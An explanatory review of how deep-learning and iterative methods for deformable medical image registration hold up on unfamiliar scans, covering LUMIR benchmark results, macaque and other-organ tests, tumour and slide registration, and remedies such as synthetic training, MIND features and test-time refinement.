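The field of view is the region that an image covers. Changing it mainly changes the amount of background. Unlike a change in resolution, it doesn't alter how many millimetres each filter spans. The uncropped grid has 13.6 million voxels, almost exactly twice as many as the cropped one. Chen and colleagues give the volume of a typical brain in LUMIR's template space as about 1.9 litres, or 1.9 million voxels at 1 mm, which would fill 27% of the cropped grid and 14% of the uncropped one.

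Extra background can affect values inside the brain if a network has a layer that rescales its input by an average over the whole image. If the background is 0 and the brain averages 100, the image average is 27 with the crop and 14 without it. Dividing by this average turns a typical brain voxel into 3.7 with the crop and 7.1 without it, so later layers receive values about twice as large in the uncropped image, although the brain hasn't changed. A network might also depend on where the brain lies relative to the edges of the image. Jena and colleagues call what they removed padding, but if the scans still included the face and neck, the crop may also have removed some distracting tissue. They didn't test these possible explanations.

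VFA's training scans were stored with the axes running towards the patient's right, front and top (RAS). The DICOM standard for medical images uses left, back and top (LPS), so the head faces the other way in the grid. Switching to LPS made no significant difference to VFA. It is therefore risky to rely on intuition about which departures from the training format are harmless, because most people would probably guess that turning a head around is a bigger change than leaving a black margin beside it.

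Cropping to the training size isn't always possible either. Jena and colleagues point out that the anatomy of interest may not fit inside the cropped image.

### Earlier tests with thick slices

In their 2024 paper on implicit optimisation, Jena and colleagues tested twelve versions of older networks, including VoxelMorph, TransMorph and SynthMorph, on brain scans from sources outside the networks' training data. Two of the collections, IBSR18 and CUMC12, have anisotropic voxels, and the slices in CUMC12 are 3 mm thick. They ran the networks on these scans at the original spacing and again after resampling to 1 mm.

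According to a figure caption in the paper, performance drops on anisotropic scans, except with the researchers' own method, DIO. The paper's table gives little support for this. When the scans were cropped to the training size, eight of the twelve networks scored lower on anisotropic scans in IBSR18, but nine of the twelve scored higher on them in CUMC12. No score changed by more than about 0.02.

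Thick slices may still make registration less accurate. Resampling didn't restore the detail missing from the original scans, so the comparison shows only the effect of the voxels' shape. Some of the networks were also already so inaccurate that a further loss would have been hard to detect. VoxelMorph scored 0.51 on the resampled IBSR18 scans and 0.52 on the originals, while DIO, which runs an iterative solver on learned features, scored 0.77 on both. Most of the loss in accuracy may have come from other differences between these scans and the training set. The scans came from different scanners, and other groups had removed the skulls and aligned the brains by different procedures.

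In the same experiment, extra margins affected some networks more than others. On anisotropic IBSR18 scans, the score for one version of LapIRN, a network that predicts the displacement field at several scales, fell from 0.621 with cropping to 0.576 without it. SymNet, which deforms both images towards each other, scored 0.712 in both cases. VFA's strong sensitivity to an uncropped scan may therefore come from its own design.

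### Failures with and without an error message

Several networks in the 2024 experiment couldn't run at all in some settings. TransMorph, VoxelMorph and SynthMorph accepted only scans cropped to the training size. When the researchers resampled IBSR18 to 1 mm without cropping, the scans had different dimensions, and none of the twelve networks could process a pair. Many networks stack the fixed and moving images as two channels of one volume, which requires both images to have the same dimensions.

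A failure that stops the program, as when VFA ran out of memory at 0.6 mm, is inconvenient but fairly safe because nobody receives a displacement field that could be mistaken for a good one. On the uncropped NIMH scans, VFA failed silently. It produced a displacement field for each pair, and the researchers noticed a problem because the Dice scores were lower than they expected. A clinic registering two scans of a new patient would usually have no labels from which to calculate a Dice score.

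A silent failure can also produce a plausible image. Chen and colleagues scaled the brightness of the LUMIR training scans so that white matter averaged 110, but many other pipelines scale images to a range from 0 to 1. In the simplified network described earlier, whose arrows grow and shrink in proportion to brightness, changing white matter from 110 to 1 would shorten a correct arrow of 4 mm to less than 0.04 mm. The output would be almost the same as the image before deformable registration. It would have sharp anatomy and no folds, and the affine step would already have put the brain in roughly the right place, so a quick look might not reveal that the network had done almost nothing. Real networks aren't usually this sensitive, but the example shows why a plausible image is weak evidence that the preprocessing was right.

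Attempts to prevent visible failures can cause errors that go unnoticed. For example, a hospital's software might automatically shrink any scan that is too large for the graphics processor, or crop it to the size the network accepts. This avoids an error message, but shrinking loses detail and cropping may cut off the edge of an organ. If the software doesn't record the change, the clinician has no reason to suspect it. Before registration, software could compare each scan's spacing, dimensions and orientation with those of the training set, since the file normally contains this information. It would be harder to detect a skipped shading correction or skull removal that had cut into the brain.

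Iterative methods can fail silently too, for example with the wrong similarity measure, but they depend less on a fixed image format.

### Noise, movement and missing anatomy

Chen and colleagues say networks may struggle with corrupted images, as well as with unusual resolutions, sampling schemes and image sizes. Neither they nor Jena and colleagues, in *The LUMirage*, tested the effect of corruption separately, so the LUMIR results may not hold for a patient who moved during the scan. Movement can blur an MRI scan or add faint repeated edges, and a network or an iterative program might match those edges to real anatomy in the other image.

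A partial field of view is a different problem from the margins in the cropping experiment. If one scan ends below the top of the brain, the top of the brain in the other scan has nothing to match, and the software can only extend the displacements from nearby tissue. Jena and colleagues mention MR angiography, which images blood vessels, as a case where the field of view can be limited and the voxels highly anisotropic. Such scans are hard to convert to a standard format without discarding anatomy or filling space with invented values.

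## What happens when the tissue comes from another organ, species or specimen?

In the brain tests described so far, both scans came from people, and every large structure in one brain had a counterpart in the other. A network may also receive scans of another species, another part of the body or a patient who has had surgery, or images of tissue on a glass slide. Two teams have taken networks trained on human scans and tested them on monkeys, but tests that isolate the effect of an unfamiliar organ are much harder to find.

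### Macaque brains

The LUMIR organisers and their critics both took networks trained on human brains and ran them on T1-weighted macaque scans from the same public collection. The networks aligned each macaque brain with another macaque brain, not with a human one.

A macaque brain is much smaller than a human one and has fewer folds. Chen and colleagues resampled 57 scans to 1 mm and then enlarged them by a factor of 1.5. They affinely aligned one brain to the human template, checked the result by eye, and aligned the others to that brain. Jena and colleagues, who consider the human template a questionable choice, aligned 116 scans to a macaque scan with 0.3 mm voxels. Their scans formed 13,340 ordered pairs.

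Both teams labelled the scans with nBEST, a program that outlines three tissue types (grey matter, white matter and fluid) and six deep structures. LUMIR reports one average for all nine, while the re-evaluation reports the two groups separately. To make the studies comparable, the last column of the table combines the re-evaluation's Dice scores, giving each of the nine labels equal weight.

| Method | LUMIR, all nine | Re-evaluation, tissues | Re-evaluation, deep structures | Re-evaluation, all nine |
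|---|---|---|---|---|
| MadeForLife | 0.777 | – | – | – |
| FireANTs Greedy | 0.775 | 0.829 | 0.735 | 0.766 |
| honkamj | 0.773 | – | – | – |
| FireANTs SyN | 0.766 | 0.823 | 0.708 | 0.746 |
| VoxelMorph | 0.756 | – | – | – |
| VFA | 0.692 | 0.822 | 0.729 | 0.760 |
| No deformation | 0.665 | – | – | – |

In LUMIR, VFA came last of the 21 methods, raising the overlap by only 0.027 while most raised it by about 0.1. In the re-evaluation, VFA was almost level with FireANTs Greedy and slightly ahead of SyN on the deep structures. Jena and colleagues also report a Cohen's d of 1.016 between Greedy and VFA on these structures, which would be a large effect. But the Dice scores are a safer guide, because their averages differ by 0.006 and their standard deviations are about 0.16, which gives a d of about 0.04 by the usual formula.

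The reverse happened with human T1-weighted scans, where the organisers obtained the good result for VFA and the critics the bad one. Jena and colleagues suggest that poor preprocessing in LUMIR worsened VFA's results on the macaques. They may be right, because the original scans had voxels of 0.3 to 0.8 mm. Macaque cortex is about 2 mm thick, so it spans six or seven voxels at 0.3 mm but only about two at 1 mm. Enlarging the 1 mm image afterwards spreads those two values over three voxels without adding detail. However, the other networks performed adequately on the LUMIR scans, including VoxelMorph, which is usually among the weakest. VFA seems unusually sensitive to how a scan has been prepared, as it was with uncropped human scans.

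On macaques, LUMIR's best network, MadeForLife, beat the iterative method FireANTs Greedy by only 0.002. On human T1-weighted scans from NIMH, the best network led the best iterative method by 0.019. Chen and colleagues caution against comparing macaque scores directly with human ones, because the macaque labels are much coarser. Coarse labels could also hide differences between methods.

### Why contrast may matter more than species

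In the re-evaluation, VFA scored 0.007 lower than FireANTs Greedy on macaque tissues but 0.244 lower on T2-weighted human scans. This seems odd at first, since human brains should resemble the network's training data more than macaque brains do.

The explanation may be the order of brightness, which is the same in T1-weighted scans of both species but reversed in T2-weighted ones. Filters that learned to respond to borders in human T1-weighted scans should then respond to them in macaques too. The folds of the cortex lie in different places in macaques, but they also differ from one person to the next, so a network trained on thousands of pairs of human scans has to find the match from the two images it receives rather than rely on one fixed map of the folds.

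This is a reasonable account of one network in one study. LUMIR's results for the same network, VFA, suggest the opposite. VFA trailed FireANTs Greedy by 0.018 on T2-weighted human scans and by 0.083 on macaques. Scan preparation could explain much of the difference in both studies. For example, Jena and colleagues describe removing the skull only for the macaque scans. The safest conclusion is that a change of species alone doesn't have to cause a failure if the contrast is familiar and both brains are from the same species.

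### How other organs differ from the brain

Macaque brains, like human brains, are enclosed in a skull. As Chen and colleagues point out, the skull limits how far anything can move. Affine alignment removes much of the remaining difference. In LUMIR's familiar test set, matching landmarks were on average only 4.4 mm apart before any deformable registration, so a network trained on such pairs has mostly learned to make corrections of a few millimetres. By contrast, the uterus moved by 25 mm on average in the brachytherapy study mentioned earlier.

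Lungs also slide along the inside of the ribcage. When a person breathes in, the lower part of the lung moves down, while the ribs beside it move much less and in a different direction. Suppose a lung voxel moves 15 mm and the neighbouring voxel in the chest wall doesn't move. With 1 mm voxels, VoxelMorph's smoothness penalty adds 15² = 225 for this pair. If the field instead spreads the change over 15 steps of 1 mm each, the penalty is 15 × 1² = 15. The penalty therefore favours the second field, which wrongly moves a layer of tissue about 15 mm thick by amounts between the lung's and the chest wall's. The same penalty does little harm in the brain, where neighbouring tissue mostly moves together.

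Brightness can also change. As a person breathes out, the lung holds less air and looks brighter on CT, so the same piece of lung has different values in two scans from the same machine. The iterative program deedsBCV has features to handle sliding organs, large movements of small structures and this change in lung brightness. Brain scans alone would not train a network to handle any of these.

Gas in the bowel causes a different problem. It appears black on CT, and a pocket visible in one scan may be gone by the next. Software that matches brightness can shrink the pocket to nothing or stretch another pocket to fill the space. Either result may look convincing even though the bowel wall didn't move that way.

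Soft organs change shape with the patient's posture. *Are Vision Foundation Models Ready for Out-of-the-Box Medical Image Registration?* (2025) includes the task of aligning PET-CT with breast MRI. Patients lie on their backs for the PET-CT scan and face down for the MRI, which changes the shape of the breast considerably.

### Tests on other organs

A direct test would take a network trained on one organ, run it unchanged on another, and measure the error using landmarks or outlines. None of the studies below does exactly this, though several come close.

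The closest study is *UniReg* (2025), which presents a single network for several parts of the body and is unrelated to Shao and Joshi's network of the same name. Its developers tested it without retraining on two new tasks, one involving lung tumours and the other abdominal scans. On the lung task, it raised the Dice score from 0.671 to 0.740 without any folding. The paper also reports that most networks trained for a single task often failed on these tasks unless they were retrained. This is the most direct evidence that task-specific networks don't transfer. But a new task doesn't necessarily involve a new organ, and a change of scanner or image format may have contributed as much to the failures as the anatomy did.

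Shao and Joshi provide the best evidence that networks can handle unfamiliar anatomy. Their networks trained only on random coloured shapes and still aligned chest X-rays. However, they produced every deformation by smoothing random motion, so neighbouring points always moved together. Deformations made this way can't include a lung sliding past a rib or a gas pocket disappearing. Their result suggests that unfamiliar anatomy is not an obstacle in itself, but it doesn't cover the kinds of movement that make the chest and abdomen difficult to align.

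*Pretraining Deformable Image Registration Networks with Random Images* (2025) applied a similar idea to real lungs. A TransMorph network first learned from random images and then trained on lung CT scans from just four people. On six other people, its landmark errors were within two voxels. The pretraining helped a good deal, but the network was still less accurate than deedsBCV and ConvexAdam, which optimise each image pair separately. Because the network had trained on lungs, this tested learning from very little data rather than transfer between organs.

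Studies of abdominal registration often test a network on new patients but not on new anatomy. In *Inter-fraction deformable image registration using unsupervised deep learning for CBCT-guided abdominal radiotherapy*, Xie, Lei and colleagues (2023) trained a network on cone-beam CT scans from 20 patients with pancreatic or liver cancer. Radiotherapy machines take these lower-quality scans before treatment. They ran the network without retraining on 21 other patients and report an average landmark error of 1.91 mm. The landmarks were implanted markers and points such as the tip of a rib, and the Dice scores covered only bone, so these results don't show whether the network aligned the bowel correctly.

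Many developers of new methods assume that trained networks transfer poorly to unfamiliar images. *BINDER* (2026) attributes most errors of learned registration to a mismatch between training and test data, and *Implicit Deformable Medical Image Registration with Learnable Kernels* (2025) says that current networks perform poorly on anatomical variations absent from their training data. Both papers make these claims as background, citing earlier work. Chen and colleagues are more cautious, saying that it isn't clear how pretrained networks would behave on an organ they weren't trained on. Their caution seems right, because a hospital has good reasons to expect a brain network to do badly on lungs but no reliable estimate of how badly.

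It is also becoming harder to know which organs a network was trained on. The breast study tested vision models with very broad training, and its researchers suspected that these models might do relatively well on the organs visible in a breast scan because many had already been trained on abdominal CT or MRI showing such organs.

### Tissue with no counterpart

Disease and surgery can cause a more basic problem, because a displacement field has an arrow for every voxel in the fixed image, whether or not a correct arrow exists. Suppose a surgeon removes a brain tumour and the cavity fills with fluid. If the scan taken after the operation is the fixed image, the voxels in the cavity get arrows into the earlier scan. There was no cavity then, so none of these arrows can be correct. The software might point them at the nearest ventricle, because it also contains fluid. The brightness would match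 well, but the field would wrongly stretch the ventricle into the space where the tumour had been.

Swelling is slightly different because the swollen tissue was present in the earlier scan, so a correct arrow exists. But the tissue has moved and its brightness has changed, so the software has to match regions that no longer look alike. LUMIR tested neither swelling nor large tumours.

Registration can also make a lesion disappear. Suppose a lesion occupies positions 11 to 16 along a line in the moving image, and the fixed image has no lesion. If the arrows from fixed voxels 10 and 11 point to positions 10 and 17, the software never reads the six voxels in between, and the warped image contains no lesion. The positions still increase along the line, so there is no folding. The warped image also matches the fixed image better than it would if the lesion had been kept. The breast MRI study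 includes a task that checks whether a method suppresses a lesion in the moving image to match the fixed image.

The usual workaround is to have someone outline the affected region and to leave that region out of D, the similarity term. R then fills in the arrows there from the surrounding tissue. This stops the software from matching a tumour to something else, but the arrows inside the region are only a smooth guess.

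### Scans before and after brain tumour treatment

The most relevant recent study is *Is Deformable Image Registration Ready for Brain Metastasis Reirradiation Dose Accumulation?* (2026). A brain metastasis is a tumour that has spread to the brain from a cancer elsewhere. If it grows back after radiotherapy, clinicians may want to irradiate it again, so they need to know how much radiation each part of the brain has already received. To add up the two doses, they have to align the earlier scan with the later one.

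In 87 cases with recurrent tumours, the study compared iterative methods with networks trained to match healthy brains from different people. For each case, the researchers used the displacement field to warp the outline of the earlier tumour onto the later scan. They then compared the overlap and volume of the warped outline and the later tumour's outline.

VFA was among the weaker networks when used without adjustment. UGI, a general-purpose network, did worse than the networks trained specifically on healthy brains, so broader training did not help here. VFA and UGI improved the most with further optimisation on each patient's own scans. Methods that optimise the registration for each pair of scans gave the best agreement in tumour volume, especially SINR and a version of FireANTs that gives extra weight to the tumour.

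These results can't show how much of the difficulty came from the tumours, because the test scans differed from the training scans in other ways too. The networks had trained on pairs of scans from different people, while each test pair came from one patient at two dates. The test patients had also received an injected agent that makes tumours bright, unlike the people in the training scans.

The measure itself is open to question too. Suppose that a round tumour 10 mm across grows to 20 mm by invading the brain around it, without pushing anything aside. Its volume increases eightfold. The healthy tissue that it invaded hasn't moved, so the correct arrows have zero length and the warped outline should still be 10 mm across. Compared with the new outline, it scores

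Dice = 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 8) ≈ 0.22

If a tumour has grown by invading nearby tissue, a registration that stretches the old tumour to fill the new one is wrong, but the overlap between the two outlines would still score 1. The registration would also stretch the old radiation dose by the same amount, although the invaded tissue was outside the tumour when the patient received that dose. If the tumour had grown by pushing its surroundings aside, some stretching would be correct. Real tumours can do both, so a high overlap is weak evidence that the deformation field would add up doses correctly. Landmarks in the healthy tissue around the tumour would be a useful second measure.

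### Stained slides

Pathologists examine tissue removed by surgery or needle biopsy. A laboratory preserves the tissue, embeds it in wax, cuts it into slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stains them, because unstained slices are nearly transparent. The standard pair of stains, haematoxylin and eosin, colours cell nuclei blue-purple and most other material pink. Other stains mark cells that contain a particular protein, often in brown. Researchers register slides with different stains to see which proteins occur in which part of a tumour.

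Laboratories usually stain neighbouring slices, so the two slides show different tissue. A cell present in one slice may be absent from the next, so registration can at best match larger structures such as glands and ducts. A blade can also tear a slice, part of it can come off the glass, and the tissue can fold over itself. A tear separates neighbouring points, which the smoothness penalty discourages just as it discourages sliding in the lung.

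Tissue also shrinks during laboratory processing, and not always evenly. If a specimen 20 mm wide shrinks by 10% around its centre, each edge moves by 1 mm, which is 4,000 pixels at a common slide-scanner setting of 0.25 micrometres per pixel. Registration software therefore normally starts by aligning much smaller copies of the images.

Two laboratories can use the same stain and get different shades, because their recipes, slice thicknesses and scanners differ. A network trained on slides from one laboratory could adapt its early layers to those shades, much as a brain network can adapt to T1-weighted scans. Pallua (2026), in *Optical Imaging for Biomedical Applications*, writes that differences between laboratories in optical imaging generally can be hard to tell apart from real biological variation without common standards for acquiring and processing images.

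Two public competitions have compared methods for registering slides. ANHIR, held in 2019, used 481 pairs drawn from 355 images with 18 stains. The best methods had an average landmark error of 0.44% of the image diagonal, or 44 pixels for an image with a 10,000-pixel diagonal. They began with a rough but robust alignment, and their developers had tuned them carefully to the data. ACROBAT, held in 2022, was larger, with 4,212 slides from 1,152 people, but covered only breast cancer. Entrants had to align slides stained for particular proteins to slides of the same tumour stained with haematoxylin and eosin, and quite different kinds of method did well.

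These competitions show that software can align slides with different stains accurately when its developers know what to expect. Neither competition's main results separate the effects of an unfamiliar stain, organ or laboratory, so it remains unclear how much accuracy a trained network loses when one of these was absent from its training. To measure that loss, researchers would have to train a network on slides from one laboratory and run it unchanged on slides from another, then repeat the comparison for stains and organs.

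### From specimens to MRI

Matching a slide to an MRI scan of the same organ adds further difficulties. The slide is flat and the scan is three-dimensional, so the software first has to find the plane of the scan that the slice came from, which rarely lines up exactly with the rows of voxels. The colours of a stain have no simple relation to MRI brightness. The organ has also changed shape since the scan, because the body no longer holds it in place and the preserving fluid has stiffened and shrunk it.

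Researchers often use intermediate images. They may scan the removed organ by MRI before cutting it, then photograph the surface of the tissue block before cutting each slice. These blockface photographs show the tissue before slicing and mounting on glass distort it. Researchers can then match each slide to its own photograph, and the stack of photographs to the MRI scan.

Jena and colleagues use this kind of work to argue for iterative methods. They point out that slides, blockface photographs and removed brain hemispheres rarely come in a standard position or resolution, while most networks are designed for images in the same format as their training images. A single hemisphere also lacks half the anatomy that a network trained on whole brains has learned to align. The argument is plausible, especially since VFA ran out of memory on MRI scans far coarser than any slide, but they didn't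 test any method on such specimens.

Pallua agrees that registration becomes harder when slides are combined with radiological scans, and recommends that researchers report its accuracy as a main result instead of treating it as an unreported preparatory step. The editorial contains no measurements of its own, so a laboratory that wants to use a trained network on its specimens would first need to mark matching landmarks on some of its own slides and scans.

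## Can broader training or refinement at test time prevent the failure?

A network trained only on T1-weighted brains can learn rules that fail on other images. One remedy is to train it on images so varied that such rules fail in training too. Others convert the scans into a form that changes less with contrast, or continue optimising on the new pair of scans after the network predicts. All of these have improved results on some unfamiliar images, but nobody has shown that any of them works on every kind, and most reduce accuracy, take more time or need extra data.

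### Training on synthetic images

SynthMorph, the brain registration network by Hoffmann and colleagues, learns without real scans. Each training step starts with two label maps, which give the structure at each voxel but no brightness. In the original version, these could be random geometric shapes. The later version, which also performs the affine alignment, uses maps of real brains. The software randomly shifts, rotates, stretches and deforms each map, then turns it into an image by giving the structures random brightness values and adding random artefacts and blur. The network predicts a transformation from the two images. The software applies this to the moving label map and measures its overlap with the fixed one.

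In one training step, white matter might have a brightness of 200 and grey matter 90, and in the next, 30 and 150. A network that treated the brighter side of the border as white matter would be wrong about half the time, and training would adjust its weights away from that rule because the overlap would be poor. The score isn't calculated from the images, so the network can't score well just by matching brightness. The developers deliberately make the images more varied than real scans.

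Developers can also choose which anatomy the overlap score counts. If it counts only tissue inside the skull, training doesn't reward the network for aligning the neck or tongue. This is why Hoffmann and colleagues say that users don't need to remove the skull from their images before registration.

In LUMIR, Chen and colleagues ran SynthMorph with its published weights. Its average Dice score fell by 0.019 from T1 to T2, 0.060 from T1 to T2* and 0.048 from T1 to FLAIR. The falls for MadeForLife, the best network on those contrasts, were about twice as large. But SynthMorph started from a much lower T1 score (0.716, compared with 0.781 for MadeForLife), so it had less room to fall. Its score was 0.038 below MadeForLife's on T2 and less than 0.01 below on T2* and FLAIR. On the measure that focuses on harder cases, SynthMorph had the best FLAIR score of all 21 methods.

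Synthetic training therefore seems to make registration somewhat less accurate on clear T1-weighted scans but steadier elsewhere. On LUMIR's main test set, SynthMorph scored 0.063 below the winner, though the winner, unlike SynthMorph, had trained on thousands of similar scans. The results also don't show how well SynthMorph handles unprepared scans, its main selling point, because LUMIR's organisers had already preprocessed the images.

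Researchers have also trained a network on synthetic images, then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on real ones such as brain MRI or lung CT. In one set of experiments, the fine-tuned network gave the most consistent results across datasets and needed fewer training passes and less real data than a network trained from scratch. Random shapes and varying contrast were essential for transfer between organs, but the best synthetic data differed between tasks. A hospital using this approach would need some scans of the new kind and someone to do the training, so the method suits a planned change of scanner better than a single unusual patient.

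### Replacing brightness with local structure

In *Strategies for Robust Deep Learning Based Deformable Registration*, Honkamaa and Marttinen (2025) describe their entry for the second LUMIR competition. They had won the first with the network honkamj. In the second, entrants again had to train on T1-weighted scans, but the tests included pairs with different contrasts. Their main change was to convert both scans with MIND before giving them to the network. Iterative programs normally use MIND to measure similarity instead, as FireANTs did on the mixed 9.4-tesla pairs.

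MIND describes each voxel by how much its surroundings resemble those of its six neighbours. For a voxel x and a neighbour in direction r, the value is

MIND(x, r) = exp(−P(x, x + r) ÷ V(x))

P is the squared difference in brightness between a small patch around x and the same-sized patch around the neighbour. V is the average of P over all six neighbours. Each voxel gets six values, one per direction.

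A simple example uses single-voxel patches and a grey-matter voxel with white matter on one side and grey matter on the other five. In the earlier T1-weighted example, grey matter was 55 and white matter 80, so P is 25² = 625 towards the white matter and 0 in the other directions. V is 625 ÷ 6, or about 104, which gives a MIND value of exp(−6), about 0.002, towards the white matter and 1 everywhere else. In the T2-weighted example, the values were 60 and 40, so P is 400 and V about 67. The MIND values are the same because squaring removes the sign of the brightness change and dividing by V removes its size.

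The two scans agree less closely where three tissues meet. If the same voxel has fluid on one side and white matter on the other, its two low values are 0.019 and 0.132 in the T1-weighted scan and 0.011 and 0.228 in the T2-weighted one. These values are still far more alike across the scans than the original brightness values. But MIND can't recover a border that one of the scans doesn't show. In nearly uniform tissue, V is so small that the result mostly reflects noise.

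During training, Honkamaa and Marttinen still computed the similarity term from the original T1-weighted images. The table shows average Dice scores from the competition's public validation set. "Other T1" means T1-weighted scans from a different dataset or taken at a different magnet strength.

| Version of the network | Familiar T1 | Other T1 | T1–T2 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original brightness | 0.777 | 0.762 | 0.284 |
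| MIND inputs | 0.776 | 0.759 | 0.733 |
| MIND inputs and all other changes | 0.783 | 0.765 | 0.745 |

The first row supports the LUMIR organisers' expectation that networks would do much worse on pairs with different contrasts. This network has the same basic design as the winner of the first LUMIR competition, yet it scored 0.284 on T1–T2 pairs. Pairs of human brains in that competition scored between 0.52 and 0.58 before any deformation, so the network almost certainly made the alignment worse. Adding MIND fixed most of this and lowered scores on T1-weighted scans by no more than 0.003. The other changes, including extra training terms, varied inputs and averaging five networks, added little by comparison.

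T2-weighted scans were absent from training, so this does test the network on an unfamiliar contrast. But the developers reported the scores themselves, before the final test, and could check the public leaderboard while they were still changing the network. They say other modalities and parts of the body need further research.

### Features from a model trained on photographs

*FMIR, a Foundation Model-Based Image Registration Framework for Robust Image Registration* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces the registration network's early layers with DINO, a large vision model trained on ordinary photographs. FMIR passes each scan through DINO slice by slice, keeping DINO's weights frozen, and stacks the features into a volume. A smaller trained network then uses them to predict the displacement field, first coarsely and then finely. Shao and Joshi's UniReg used frozen filters in a similar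 way, but on two-dimensional images.

FMIR also guards against overfitting. DINO produces 768 features for each patch of a slice. At each training step, FMIR keeps a random 256 of them, so the later layers can't depend on any particular feature.

The researchers trained FMIR on heart MRI and tested it on abdominal CT, then did the reverse. This comes much closer to directly testing an unfamiliar organ than most registration studies do, though the type of scan changed too. The table shows average Dice scores.

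| Training scans | Tested on heart MRI | Tested on abdominal CT |
|---|---|---|
| No deformation | 0.581 | 0.309 |
| Heart MRI | 0.798 | 0.402 |
| Heart MRI, with labels | 0.872 | 0.371 |
| Abdominal CT | 0.733 | 0.491 |
| Abdominal CT, with labels | 0.709 | 0.568 |
| Both | 0.789 | 0.509 |
| Both, with labels | 0.762 | 0.445 |

Without labels, the network trained on abdomens achieved about 70% of the heart-trained network's improvement on hearts. The network trained on hearts achieved only about half of the possible improvement on abdomens. Transfer from hearts to abdomens was probably harder because each heart pair came from one patient at two points in the heartbeat, while each abdominal pair came from two different people.

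Training with labels improved accuracy on the organ used for training and reduced it on the other. Jena and colleagues had found the same pattern with brain scans from new sources. Training on both organs gave only slightly lower scores than training on the tested organ alone when no labels were used, but much lower scores when they were.

It is hard to say how much the photographs helped, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train an ordinary network on one organ and test it on the other. Their abdomen-trained network came impressively close to a VoxelMorph trained on hearts (0.733 vs. 0.753), but they compared FMIR with no iterative method, and a hospital would also want to know whether FireANTs or a similar program would have done better. The random choice of features seems less important than they suggest. Without it, the scores on the unfamiliar organ fell by only 0.013 and 0.002, and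 they fell a lot only when the team replaced DINO with a different vision model after training.

On familiar heart scans, FMIR was more accurate than the other networks tested. It took 0.62 seconds per image pair, while VoxelMorph took 0.18.

### Training on many organs

uniGradICON is a single network trained on datasets from several parts of the body. Training one network this way is difficult because different organs need different settings. A lung needs a more flexible field than a brain, so no single value of λ suits both when R simply penalises rough fields.

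They replaced this penalty with one based on a round trip. The network registers image A to image B, then B to A, and following one set of arrows and then the other should bring every point back to where it started. The penalty measures how much the round-trip error changes between neighbouring points. Suppose the points at positions 10 and 11 return to 10.5 and 11.5. Both are off by 0.5, so the penalty is zero. If both return to 10.5 instead, they have collapsed into one point, and the penalty is high. This discourages folding without favouring small or stiff deformations, so the same setting can work for every organ.

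In LUMIR, uniGradICON ranked 14th of 21 on the main test set, with a Dice score 0.043 below the winner's. The strongest networks trained on LUMIR's brain scans also beat it on most of the unfamiliar scans. Chen and colleagues conclude that a general network is attractive mainly where training a specialised network isn't practical.

The heart experiment by Zhang and colleagues gave a different result. Without retraining, uniGradICON scored 0.789 and outperformed six of the networks trained on those heart scans, with only FMIR scoring higher. The specialised networks were trained on 85 patients, compared with 3,384 people in LUMIR, which may explain why broad training did better than specialised training in one study and worse in the other. But Zhang and colleagues don't say whether uniGradICON's own training data included these hearts, and such overlap is likely to become harder to rule out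 as general networks are trained on more public datasets.

Adapting a general network to one task doesn't always help. One LUMIR team fine-tuned uniGradICON on the competition's training scans, changing relatively few of the network's parameters. The fine-tuned network scored 0.735, slightly below the original's 0.742.

### Refinement on the new pair

Test-time refinement gives a network feedback that it doesn't get in a single pass. In uniGradICON, each of the 50 refinement steps changes the network's weights, so a slightly different network registers each patient's pair of images.

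LUMIR included uniGradICON with and without refinement, so we can isolate the effect of refinement. Refinement moved uniGradICON from 14th to 9th place on the main test set. The table shows average Dice scores, with FireANTs Greedy for comparison.

| Scans | uniGradICON | uniGradICON, refined | FireANTs Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set, T1 | 0.742 | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| NIMH, T2 | 0.706 | 0.727 | 0.723 |
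| NIMH, T2* | 0.628 | 0.639 | 0.649 |
| NIMH, FLAIR | 0.641 | 0.650 | 0.652 |
| Macaque, T1 | 0.757 | 0.767 | 0.775 |
| Time per pair on an ordinary processor | 17 s | 1,266 s | 61 s |

Refinement helped on every kind of scan. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may close gaps caused by distribution shift, but the gains on T2*, FLAIR and macaque scans were only about half as large as those on the main test set. On all three, the refined network still scored slightly lower than FireANTs Greedy, which took about a twentieth of the time. A graphics processor would make refinement much faster, but it would speed up FireANTs too.

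Another LUMIR entry, DutchMasters, came seventh on the main test set and first on several tasks that matched a template to a patient's brain. During refinement, the gradients of D and R sometimes pull an arrow in opposite directions, and DutchMasters removes the conflicting part of one of them before each step. Registration took at least 24 minutes per pair on an ordinary processor. The two highest-ranked entries on the main test set used no refinement, so a good network can do well without it on scans like these.

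*Reg-TTR, Test-Time Refinement for Fast, Robust and Accurate Image Registration* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the delay by leaving the network unchanged and directly adjusting the arrows it predicts. About ten steps are usually enough. The objective combines cross-correlation, a smoothness penalty and SSIM, a measure that compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of two small regions.

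On abdominal CT, Reg-TTR raised uniGradICON's Dice score from 0.533 to 0.568 and added 0.56 seconds to the runtime. uniGradICON's built-in refinement raised it only to 0.540 and added about 30 seconds. These gains are useful, but large boundary errors remained, with Reg-TTR reducing the 95th-percentile boundary distance (HD95) only from 20.20 to 20.15 mm.

The size of the steps may explain this. The optimiser changes each arrow by at most about 0.1 units per step. If the units are voxels, ten steps can move the end of an arrow by about one voxel, or 2 mm in these scans. That is enough to improve a nearly correct alignment, but not to correct the position of an organ that is 20 mm out of place.

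Chen, He and colleagues also found that the Dice score levelled off and sometimes dropped as refinement continued, which they could see because they had labels. The program stops early if the objective fails to improve for three steps in a row, but this doesn't help when the objective keeps improving while the anatomical alignment gets worse. The researchers don't say whether uniGradICON had already been trained on scans from this public collection, so the experiment may not have tested unfamiliar images.

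### Putting the optimiser inside the network

Deep Implicit Optimization (DIO), by Jena and colleagues, builds optimisation into the method from the start. Its network converts each scan into feature images but does not predict the displacement arrows. An iterative solver finds those by aligning the feature images afresh for each pair of scans.

To train the network, the software has to know how a change in its weights would change the solver's final answer. Tracing this back through hundreds of solver steps would require too much memory, and earlier networks that tried it could afford only a few steps. DIO uses a shortcut. When the solver has finished, it is at a minimum, where the slope of the objective is zero. If a weight w changes slightly, the minimum moves to wherever the slope is zero again. For one arrow φ and objective C,

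change in φ per unit change in w = −C_φw ÷ C_φφ

C_φφ is the curvature of the objective along φ, and C_φw is how fast the slope along φ changes with w. Suppose C = ½(φ − 2w)². The minimum is at φ = 2w, C_φφ is 1 and C_φw is −2, so the formula gives 2. Raising w by 0.1 lengthens the arrow by 0.2, whether the solver took ten steps or 500 to reach the minimum.

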